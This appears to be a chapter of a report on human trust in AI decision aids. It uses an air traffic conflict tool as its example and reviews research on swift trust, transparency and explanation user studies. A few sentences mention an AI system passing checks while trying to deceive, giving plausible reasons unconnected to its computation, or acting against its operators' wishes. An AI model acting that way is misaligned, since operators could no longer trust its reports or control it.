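Some teams have no time to develop a relationship. Airline pilots regularly fly with someone they met an hour earlier, and surgical teams may form for a single operation. Organisational researchers call the trust these teams need "swift trust". It seems to contradict theories in which trust starts at zero and builds slowly.

Lewicki and colleagues list several things that can raise trust before two people have any shared history, including the other person's role and reputation and the institutions that support him. People may also start out trusting. In one laboratory game the reviewers describe, participants risked money on a stranger despite little sign that the stranger would return any of it.

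When a relief controller from another centre works his first shift, his new colleague accepts his handovers without asking for reasons. She has never seen him work, so experience of him cannot justify her reliance. But she knows that an examiner has seen him work, that he holds the same licence as she does, and that he could lose it.

If a trustworthy authority certified the AI conflict tool, the controller might reasonably rely on it from the first day, as she relies on the relief controller. The authority would still have to establish that the tool was safe, and its engineers might want a detailed account of how it works. The controller would then need to ask fewer questions, because the authority would already have asked some of them.

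### What else supports trust between people

Even between people who know each other well, the effect of experience on trust depends on how they interpret it. Rempel describes a two-year study of couples in which changes in trust depended less on how a partner had behaved during conflicts than on how the other partner interpreted that behaviour. People who could attribute good motives to a partner, even when they felt the partner had behaved badly, tended to trust more two years later. Trust in turn made such generous interpretations more likely.

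The study explains why trust rises or falls, but it doesn't show that the trust is justified. It gives some reason to doubt that, because a person who already trusts someone tends to explain away bad experiences, which Rempel notes can make trust hard to dislodge. People may learn less from a single bad outcome the longer the relationship has lasted. But a single betrayal, such as infidelity or violence, can destroy even very high trust.

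Goodwill is often part of what justifies trust between people. According to Rempel, everyone wants an intimate partner to hold back their self-interest and consider the other's needs. An air traffic controller expects less of her colleagues. She assumes that the man in the next sector doesn't want aircraft to collide, and that he'd warn her if he had doubts about a handover. This assumption applies even to situations they have never faced together, where his track record would be of little use to her.

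Trust also depends on accountability. A theory by Shapiro and co-authors, also covered in the review by Lewicki and colleagues, starts with deterrence, where people keep their word because they would otherwise lose the relationship or face retaliation. They may also fear for their reputation, which the theory describes as a hostage. A controller who lies about a handover risks his reputation and his career. The conflict tool has no reputation or career to lose. Its vendor has a reputation and contracts at stake, but the fear of losing a contract works over months and protects the controller only if somebody notices the fault and reports it.

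Finally, the Warwick Business School essay notes that people share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body. Because of this, even strangers can form reasonable expectations about each other's goals and beliefs, and it is reasonable to think that a person's stated reason has something to do with why she acted. That inference is much weaker for a large language model, which can produce a plausible justification that has no reliable connection to the computation behind its answer.

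Chater and Myers then soften the contrast. Psychologists have found that people often make up explanations for their own choices without realising it, because they have no access to the processes that produced those choices. Chater and Myers argue that human relationships work anyway because people don't take such explanations at face value, but challenge each other and notice when one explanation contradicts an earlier one. They recommend testing AI in the same way, by changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes sensibly, or by pointing out a contradiction to see how the system responds. They admit that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive.

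The comparison with people counts against the argument's conclusion. If people trust each other because they can question each other, an operator who wants to trust a machine in the same way needs to keep questioning it.

### Gaining experience of a machine

Bonnie Muir applied the three components of trust from the research on couples to machines. She and Neville Moray tested the idea with people who supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, they predicted that trust would grow from predictability to dependability and then to faith, as it was supposed to in couples. Their results, published in 1996, suggested the opposite order. Operators seemed to start with faith in the machine and only later base their trust on how it behaved.

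Later experiments have cast doubt on the reversed order as well. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the original procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, also report a failure to replicate the 1996 finding and call for further attempts. It is too early to say whether trust in machines follows the human sequence or reverses it.

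However, the third premise requires only that operators can learn enough from a machine's behaviour to justify relying on it, whether or not the sequence matches. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that they can, and that being able to run a system at will and observe what it does is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while understanding its inner workings is neither. Heart patients, for example, check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker, but gradually learn to trust the device without finding out how it works. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines in much the same way.

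Shen treats an AI system as a tool, to which goodwill and integrity don't apply. What matters is whether the system will fulfil a "contract", which specifies what the user trusts it to do and in what conditions. Trustworthiness then becomes a probability:

P(S = 1 | B)

S equals 1 if the system fulfils the contract, and B is all the available evidence about its behaviour. For the conflict tool, the contract might be to give safe advice in this sector in any weather. B could include test results as well as the advisories the controller has seen.

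In one respect, people can test a machine more thoroughly than a colleague. Engineers can run the same program on the same traffic a thousand times, change one aircraft's speed, and run it again. Nobody can do this with a person, who would remember the earlier attempts and get tired. Shen concedes that a system becomes less predictable in practice when it works on inputs its users cannot control. The controller is in roughly this position, because she can't rerun yesterday's storm and learns only from the traffic she happens to get.

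She would learn little from a calm summer about how the tool performs in storms. Suppose she has seen 1,000 advisories in calm weather and 20 in storms, all of them sound. If the cases are independent, she could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3 percent in calm weather, but only one above about 14 percent in storms. A tool that failed on 5 percent of storm advisories would still have about a 36 percent chance of getting all 20 right.

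A human colleague with the same record would worry her less. If he handles heavy traffic well in calm weather, he probably copes with storms too, because he trained for both and controllers who have one skill usually have the other. Her knowledge of people, and of controllers in particular, helps her predict how he will perform in situations she hasn't seen him handle. She has no such general knowledge of conflict tools, and what she learned from the last one may not apply to this one.

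Shen accepts that explanation can help. Users who understand a model can learn more about it from fewer examples, and this understanding is useful when nobody can specify the contract fully in advance. An engineer who discovers that the tool ignores wind above a certain altitude has learned something about how it may perform in a storm without waiting for one. But Shen warns that users must then decide whether to trust the explanation, and that a transparent but weak model may deserve less trust than a stronger opaque one.

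### Wood's dog handler

Wood argues that trust does not require transparency, even between people. People are opaque, yet they trust each other in every sense that Malle and Ullman distinguish. Passing enough tests could likewise establish that an opaque weapons system is capable and reliable. If the system consistently held back when civilians were near, soldiers might even call it ethical. Sincerity seems to be the only one of Malle and Ullman's four original dimensions that it could not meet, because it is unclear how a machine could be sincere.

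Wood also doubts that adding explanations always helps, since users have to trust explanations to benefit from them. A system that explains everything will sometimes give reasons that its users recognise as wrong, and this may damage trust more than giving no reasons would. When an output comes without an explanation, users at least know that they have to judge it for themselves. Wood offers this as a possibility rather than a finding, and he accepts that good explanations can help in some settings.

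Wood uses human opacity to make his case, but he doesn't think soldiers should treat an AI system as a human colleague. Machines don't behave like people and don't deserve trust in the same ways. Some military writers have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but Wood thinks the moral horror of that practice distorts the comparison, and that children in war are too unpredictable to be a fair standard. Others prefer the image of a centaur, half human and half horse. This suggests a single creature, but the trouble with autonomous systems is that they can act independently of their operators and against their wishes.

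A trained dog is a better comparison. It can do complex work reliably, but it has a mind of its own and sometimes misbehaves. Its handler can't explain in any detail why it behaves as it does, but she knows its habits and can often sense when something is wrong. Wood considers this familiarity more important for trust than technical knowledge. He observes that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

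Wood's example of pet owners does not fully support his argument. He concedes in a footnote that trust born of familiarity may not translate directly into an ability to predict, and that owners are not always good at predicting their pets' behaviour. Trust that grows faster than the ability to predict is poorly calibrated. For example, an owner who knows her dog well may be sure that it would never bite and still be wrong.

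Wood's practical proposals reflect the fact that professional handlers do more than spend time with their dogs. He wants handlers to work with an AI system while it is still in training, find out what data it was trained on, and see which mistakes it makes. They should also try to trick it and break it. After a mission, they should help technicians diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining. He thinks this would give them "gut feelings" worth acting on when there is no time to study the data. A buyer cannot expect full obedience from a dog that someone else has trained, and Wood thinks the same is true of an AI system.

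Very few operators get this kind of experience. A vendor would normally finish training the conflict tool long before the controller saw it, and she'd have no chance to try to break it while separating real aircraft. If Wood is right about what familiarity requires, ordinary daily use doesn't provide it. His proposals also reintroduce a good deal of explanation. A handler who knows what a system learned from, and why it failed last time, knows something about its reasons, even if nobody explains the next output.

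Wood points out that fear or frenzy may lead a dog astray in one place at one time, whereas a programming error or corrupted training data in an AI system can affect every machine that runs the same software. A mistake by one machine may therefore be a sign of a defect they all share, but a handler who is familiar with only that machine could put the mistake down to its quirks.

Wood also worries about attachment. In 2009, a bomb-disposal soldier with tears in his eyes brought a damaged robot to the repair shop and asked whether "Scooby-Doo" could be put back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. The military uses such machines partly so that people don't have to take such risks. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program that technicians can load into different vehicles, so that she can sacrifice the vehicle without losing the partner she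 knows. He expects the balance between bonding and detachment to remain a problem.

As the relationship develops, Wood wants handlers to regard AI systems as collaborators with whom they pursue shared goals. His claim is about the handler's attitude, and he says it doesn't matter whether the systems are really agents. He thinks a handler who regards a system as a partner will be more alert to its independence than one who thinks of it as a hammer, but will still rank it below a human being and take responsibility for what it does. It isn't obvious that the attitude would have this effect. The bomb-disposal soldiers apparently saw their robots as partners, and this made at least one of them less careful with his own life.

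### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

If human minds are as opaque as AI systems, it may seem unfair to demand explanations only from the machines. People apparently do want more transparency from algorithms than from humans. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes, think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that many proposals for regulating AI contain a double standard. A loan officer who turns down an applicant can give a reason, but the decision may have depended, perhaps without his knowing it, on the applicant's clothes and the first few seconds of the meeting. Nobody asks him to describe what happened in his brain. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee wanted any AI system with a substantial impact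 on people's lives to explain its decisions fully, even if this delayed the use of neural networks for some purposes.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation but dispute what form it should take. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three "stances" from which one can explain behaviour. The physical stance appeals to physics and chemistry, the design stance to how the parts work together, and the intentional stance to beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she wants to save money for a house, not a catalogue of her brain states. Everyday explanations like this one pick out the few reasons that matter. Zerilli and colleagues think that people affected by an algorithm's decision need something similar, and that an account of the algorithm's "innards" would often be useless to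 them.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that explanations in terms of beliefs can miss what went wrong. Their example is the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people aboard a Boeing 737 Max 8. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high is true in a sense, but it leaves out the design flaw, which was the system's heavy reliance on one sensor. Finding and fixing that flaw requires looking at the design.

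Günther and Kasirzadeh grant that human behaviour, too, is sometimes better explained by something other than intentions. If a neurological disorder makes a patient shout obscenities, the disorder explains the behaviour better than any intention to insult. But neuroscientists can't often explain human decisions this way, whereas engineers can at least examine an algorithm's architecture and change it. Because people have this control, Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people decide. They conclude that a higher standard for algorithms should be the default, although other considerations, such as the loss of a very useful system, may override it.

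Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems are as transparent as people, but thinks the important difference lies in what remains hidden. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and much alike from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. A biased loan officer will probably be biased in familiar ways, but an algorithm may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for, and plausible reasons for its decisions may even help hide the problem.

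Hill sees no double standard in trusting people with decisions but not AI systems, because he holds both to the same standard and people happen to meet it better. If a new kind of human appeared whose hidden motives varied as much as AI systems do, he would not trust them with decisions either.

How much this matters depends on the system. A conflict tool that can only suggest headings and altitudes can behave strangely in only a limited number of ways, and a certifying authority can test much of what it might do. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can surprise its user in far more ways. Hill's strongest cases involve systems that might pursue a goal in ways no human would consider, and he doesn't try to show that every opaque system is like this.

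EASA's distinction between operational and development explainability also makes the disagreement look smaller. Zerilli and colleagues are mostly thinking of people who want to understand or challenge a decision, and a short reason in everyday terms may be enough for them. In Günther and Kasirzadeh's example, the explanation has to include the design details that engineers and accident investigators need.

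### When the comparison supports asking less

The argument from human relationships works best when the controller has seen the tool handle hundreds of conflicts between two aircraft in calm weather, has learned how each one ended, and has used the same software throughout. Her experience of the tool then resembles her experience of a reliable colleague's routine work. She can reasonably stop asking for explanations without knowing whether the tool is sincere or wishes her well.

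She has much weaker reasons to trust the tool when a storm closes part of the sector. She could still count on a colleague's training, his wish to avoid a collision and her general knowledge of how controllers think, but for the tool she has only twenty earlier storm advisories and whatever assurance the certifying authority can give. She could learn from an explanation whether the tool has taken the closed airspace into account, and that is as useful to her after a year with the system as in the first week.

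## What explanations do to decisions: the user studies

An explanation can show that the conflict tool has overlooked the closed airspace, but it changes the controller's decision only if she reads it, notices the omission and changes her mind. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people do this, and most follow the same plan. A participant looks at a case, such as a hotel review that may be fake, and sees an AI system's answer. Some participants also see an explanation, often highlighted words or similar past cases. Everyone then gives a final answer, and the researchers compare the groups.

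If a participant and the AI both end up wrong, this plan can't show whether the participant followed the AI or would have made the same mistake anyway. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, and for a second answer afterwards. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two measures that Schemmer and colleagues built on this design:

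relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers that the person corrects by taking right advice) / (all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice) / (all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

Suppose the controller works through 100 recorded conflicts in this way. In ten of them, she starts out wrong and the tool is right. She takes its advice in six, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6, and she underrelies in the other four. In another five conflicts, she starts out right and the tool is wrong. She keeps her own answer in four, so her relative self-reliance is 0.8, and she overrelies in the remaining one.

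According to Casolin and her co-authors, Schemmer and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations highlighting important features raised relative AI reliance but did not significantly change relative self-reliance. In that experiment, explanations therefore reduced underreliance without detectably changing overreliance.

### Two ways to change a decision

An explanation may help people check the system's advice. If it does, they should accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often. An explanation may also make the system seem competent, in which case people should agree with it more often whether it is right or wrong. Psychologists have found this second effect between people, who tend to agree with someone who offers an explanation even when the explanation is wrong.

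Average accuracy often can't distinguish the two. If the AI is much better at the task than the participants, anything that makes them agree with it more will also make them more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that many studies that seemed to favour explanations had this problem. In all eight that they list, including Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI would have done better without the person. Four of the eight are shown here.

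| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% correct | 74.6% correct |
| Predicting income category | 65% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
| Judging nutrition | 46% correct | 75% correct | 74% correct |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

### When people and the AI are equally good

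Bansal and his co-authors therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for 50 book reviews, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87 percent on the beer reviews, 85 percent on the book reviews and 67 percent on the LSAT questions. The review tasks paid five cents for each right answer and a bonus for accuracy above 90 percent, so nobody could earn the bonus by always following the AI.

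The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, with about 100 in each condition. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, which is the estimated percentage chance that the answer is right. Further groups also saw an explanation, which was a short written argument for the LSAT questions and, for the reviews, highlighting of the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. A second type of explanation also gave reasons for the runner-up answer, and an "adaptive" type did so only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers wrote the LSAT arguments themselves, adapting them from a preparation book, and some review participants saw passages that one of the researchers had picked by hand.

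Every group that had the AI's help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time, the AI 84 percent, and people who saw its answers and confidence scores 89 percent. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88 percent of the time. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the tasks compared with showing only the answer and confidence score.

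This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. We would expect this if people mainly treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Participants' own accounts also suggest this. Among those who saw explanations and whose accounts the researchers analysed, 42 percent mentioned using them, but only 5 percent said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the review.

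On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people found the reviews the AI got wrong easy, so they could see its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants then learned to rely on it less. One participant stopped taking the AI's advice after getting two answers wrong, and 30 percent of the book group said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 11 percent of the LSAT group. An explanation may do less harm when the operator can already recognise the errors.

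The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less when its confidence was low, as the researchers had hoped, but didn't make them significantly more accurate. Someone who doubts the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to pick the right one from the other three. Better explanations didn't help much either. On the beer reviews, 53 percent of participants found the hand-picked adaptive explanations useful, compared with 38 percent for the AI's own, but the two groups made about equally good decisions. Operators' ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation improves decisions.

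### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

It would be natural to conclude that participants relied on the AI too much and should have relied on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the LSAT data and came to a different view. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

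γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer)

Someone can have a suitable reliance level and still follow the AI in the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues compare three scores. R is the best score anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers with all the available information. Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. B is the participants' actual score. They also calculate Δ, the difference between R and the score from always following whichever is better on average, the person or the AI. The losses are then:

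reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Suppose the controller and the tool disagree about twenty conflicts, and each is right about ten. Always following one of them would give ten right decisions, and a perfect judge would make twenty, so the difference, Δ, is ten. The controller follows the tool twelve times, which is two too many. Even if she chose those twelve cases perfectly, she would make eighteen right decisions, two fewer than the perfect judge. Dividing two by Δ gives a reliance loss of 0.2. If she chose the twelve at random, she would make about ten right decisions. She would lose another eight by following the tool in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 0.8.

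Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the LSAT results. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its advice, and explanations didn't significantly reduce either kind of loss. If this is right, a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped only slightly, because participants needed some way to tell which of its answers were wrong.

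The size of the losses is less certain than the pattern. Bansal's participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so nobody knows what each of them would have answered without it. In their main estimate of R, Guo and colleagues assumed that the experiment's data were fully representative, which may have inflated the best possible score. A more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

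### The cost of checking

Guo and colleagues add in a footnote that a perfectly rational person would gain nothing from the explanations in these experiments, because they contain no information beyond the case and the AI's answer, which she already has. But real people have limited time and patience, and an explanation can save them effort.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, base their account on this saving. They argue that people choose, not always consciously, between accepting the AI's answer and engaging with the task, either by checking the answer or by working it out alone. Overreliance is then partly a choice to save effort. In a simplified version of their reasoning, checking is worthwhile when

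(1 − p) × b > c

where p is the probability that the AI is right, b is the value of a right answer and c is the verification cost. This assumes that a check always finds an error and lets the person correct it. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth ten cents on average. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

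An explanation can make checking worthwhile by lowering c, the effort that checking takes. It won't do so if people can already check the answer at a glance, or if following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit because most of them had one of these two problems. In Bansal's experiment, judging a review may have been too easy for the highlights to save much effort, while the arguments about LSAT questions were hard to follow.

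To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they overrelied on it more in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in the easy or medium mazes, but reduced it in the hard ones, where tracing a drawn route is much quicker than finding one. The estimated reduction was 1.74 in the statistical model's units, not percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.89 to 2.76. Participants also solved more of the hard mazes correctly when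 they could see the route.

In the next study, some participants received the same route as a list of directions, such as left, up, right. They overrelied more than those who saw it drawn on the maze, and about as much as those who had no explanation. If explanations worked only as a sign of competence, the list should have raised overreliance above the level with no explanation, but it didn't. Most people seem to have thought the list wasn't worth tracing through the maze.

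Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors obvious by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the participants followed the wrong advice, but only 15 people saw this version. Designers could rarely copy it, because a system that can detect its own errors can usually correct them. Still, the result suggests that people don't follow advice they know is wrong.

In a study of 114 people, participants also overrelied less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave up more for explanations that saved them more work. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for help with a medium maze than with an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

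The account also fits an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss. Making people think before they could use an AI's advice, for example by having them wait for it, reduced overreliance. On this view, the delay made it less convenient to simply accept the answer. But people also followed correct advice less often, so their overall results didn't improve.

A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanation because anyone who can follow the highlighted route to the exit without crossing a wall knows that the answer is right. Most explanations of AI systems only show which words or parts of an image influenced the output, and the output may still be wrong. A drawing of both aircraft's predicted tracks, marked with the smallest distance between them, would let the controller check the advice in a similar way to the maze route. A list giving altitude 40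 percent of the weight in the decision and speed 30 percent would not help her check it, even if the list described the model accurately.

An explanation that is easier to understand may not help people check the AI's advice. Casolin and colleagues compared feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and a combination of the two, with 274 participants. None of them improved reliance over advice alone. The explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. Perhaps a similar past case makes an answer seem familiar without showing whether the answer fits the present case.

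### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence that explanations can improve real work comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 of the factory's workers to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the AI, from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). Workers were randomly assigned to see the score alone or with a heatmap, which coloured the places the AI had flagged as possible defects.

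The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good boards that workers passed and the share of defective boards that they caught. With this measure, a worker cannot score well by passing every board.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
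| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: lung lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

Workers with heatmaps accepted 98.6 percent of the AI's right predictions, compared with 93.5 percent for workers without them, and overruled 96.9 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 86.4 percent. One would expect this pattern if people use explanations to check the AI's predictions. Both groups took about five seconds per picture. The verification-cost account offers a likely reason, which is that a worker who sees a coloured patch can look at the same spot on the faultless board and immediately see whether a component is missing.

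In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps again had higher balanced accuracy, but this time most of the gain came from less underreliance. They accepted 82.1 percent of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4 percent among those who saw only the score. They also overruled fewer of its wrong predictions, 50.8 percent compared with 57.7 percent, so the heatmaps may have slightly increased overreliance. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but she has no faultless copy of the patient's chest to compare it with, so she still has to decide whether a shadow is a lesion.

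The figures for wrong predictions depend on only about five pictures in each experiment, judging by the AI's stated accuracy, so one unusually deceptive X-ray could have noticeably changed the radiologists' result. With heatmaps, both kinds of expert did slightly better on average than the AI alone, but Senoner and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so it isn't certain that this was complementary performance.

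### Confidence scores compared with explanations

Bansal's participants did as well with a confidence score as with an explanation, and the score is much quicker to read. But the score helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the two review tasks, seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews were in the half it was least confident about, so an explanation could add little to the score.

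In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a less reliable warning. They asked 272 people to predict whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of them. The researchers chose its eight mistakes so that its confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
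|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and its accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |
| Prediction, and its confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. For the group that saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict where the first would fail. These participants saw, for example, that the AI was right for 82.5 percent of similar people. This resembles a track record broken down by type of case, which the controller lacks for storms.

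Both kinds of information made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when the number was low, and more likely to follow them when it was high. The numbers therefore worked as intended, but wrong numbers also misled participants. A conflict tool that showed 98 percent confidence in bad storm advice could mislead the controller more than one that showed no score. An explanation that revealed the missing airspace would give her a chance to notice the problem, whatever the score.

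### Quiz players and language models

In most of these experiments, the explanations came from systems that choose between a few fixed answers, but language models can write their reasons in ordinary prose. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents built on language models. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models had overtaken by the time the paper appeared.

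In one part of each match, a human team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time. Following one of the two AIs at random would have given the right answer 59.4 percent of the time, and always choosing the better of their two answers would have raised that to 77.6 percent. In 5.5 percent of cases, the team's final answer was right although neither the team nor the AIs had given that answer at first.

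The researchers found that teams underrelied on the AIs in 3.9 percent of cases and overrelied in 1.7 percent. Underreliance rose to 64.5 percent when one of the two AIs repeated the team's wrong answer while the other offered the right one. The players apparently took the agreement as confirmation. But two systems built on similar models may make the same mistake, so a second matching answer can be weaker evidence than it seems.

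One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what the players mentioned when they revised an answer. In 54.8 percent of these decisions they followed agreement between the AIs, and in 35.0 percent they used their own knowledge. They cited explanations in 4.4 percent and confidence scores in 2.2 percent. When they relied on the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time. The AIs came from different builders, so a score of 90 percent from one didn't mean the same as 90 percent from another.

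Explanations could still help when they pointed to something the players could check. Teams were 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. On one question, the first AI agreed with the players' guess with 95 percent confidence, while the second gave a different answer with 80 percent confidence. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it drew on the text of the question, and its answer was right.

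But the features that made an explanation persuasive were mostly different from those associated with a right answer. Answers were more likely to be right when the explanation showed that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently, qualities the researchers used a language model to judge. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or shared words with the question. Only grounding in evidence ranked high for both persuasiveness and correctness. Fluent prose may therefore make language models seem more competent without making their answers easier to check.

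Over the tournament, the players' success rate at choosing between AIs that disagreed rose from 27.1 to 75.0 percent. They had seen more explanations by then, but they had also learned which AIs to believe. One player told another to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro". The study cannot separate these influences because it did not assign explanations or confidence scores at random.

In another part of the match, players had to rely on an AI teammate before seeing its answer or its reasons. Any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and the team lost points if the answer was wrong. Teams could "mute" an AI to stop it from interrupting. One AI was muted after it answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ with 90 percent confidence. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams gained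 points from muting, and that these teams gained 79 percent of what they could have with perfect foresight. Judging an AI by its track record alone worked fairly well, but 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, when the AI might already have lost the team points.

### From online tasks to the control room

Most of the people in these experiments were new to both the task and the AI, and their sessions were short. Bansal's participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews or 16 on the LSAT questions. The maze studies took about 20 minutes, and the income task usually took about 15. The quiz tournament sessions were longer, at about two hours each. An operator who uses a system every day might learn to read its explanations faster, which would make it easier for her to check the AI's answers. She might also get used to the explanations and stop reading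 them.

Expertise could make an explanation more or less helpful. An expert can notice that an explanation leaves out something important, which a lay participant often can't. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people online, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, a little less than the 7.7 points for factory workers. Expertise made only a modest difference there, perhaps because comparing two pictures takes much less knowledge than checking an air traffic advisory.

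The experiments probably overstate some kinds of overreliance because their stakes are low. A controller who skips a check could lose two aircraft, whereas a participant loses only a few cents, so by the cost-benefit reasoning she should check more often. But she also has other aircraft to watch, and a minute spent on one advisory may be much harder for her to spare than for someone solving mazes at home.

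The AI systems in these studies were also wrong far more often than a certified tool would be. They made mistakes on 16 percent of the reviews, 20 percent of the mazes and 35 percent of the LSAT questions. Researchers need frequent mistakes to measure overreliance in a short session. If the conflict tool gave bad advice once in a thousand cases, about 95 percent of 50-advisory sessions would contain no bad advice. Researchers could see in such a session whether the controller reads the explanations, but they could rarely test whether she catches an error.

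## When operators ask for explanations, and what they do with them in teams

In most of the user studies, the researchers decided who would see an explanation, whereas an operator at work could choose whether to ask for one. The maze players who gave up part of their pay for an explanation came closest to that choice, but they had nothing else to attend to. Fennedy and colleagues asked their eight air traffic controllers when they would want the conflict tool to explain its advice and what they would want to know.

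The controllers came from four countries and had 7.8 years of experience on average. Three were instructors. In sessions of two hours or more, the researchers kept returning to the busy-sector scenario, in which the tool proposes moving both aircraft, and gave the controller a different goal each time. They adapted the eleven goals from a general framework for designing explanations, which other researchers had applied to tasks such as estimating house prices and preparing for an exam about birds.

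### Eleven reasons to ask

| Goal | The controller's situation | Who wanted an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report | She must record what she did and why | All eight |
| Inform others | She must tell her supervisor why the solution is the safest | Seven |
| Tell similar cases apart | The tool gives different advice on two conflicts that look alike | Six, and the other two mainly afterwards |
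| Learn from the tool | She wants to understand strategies she had not considered | Six, and the other two mainly afterwards |
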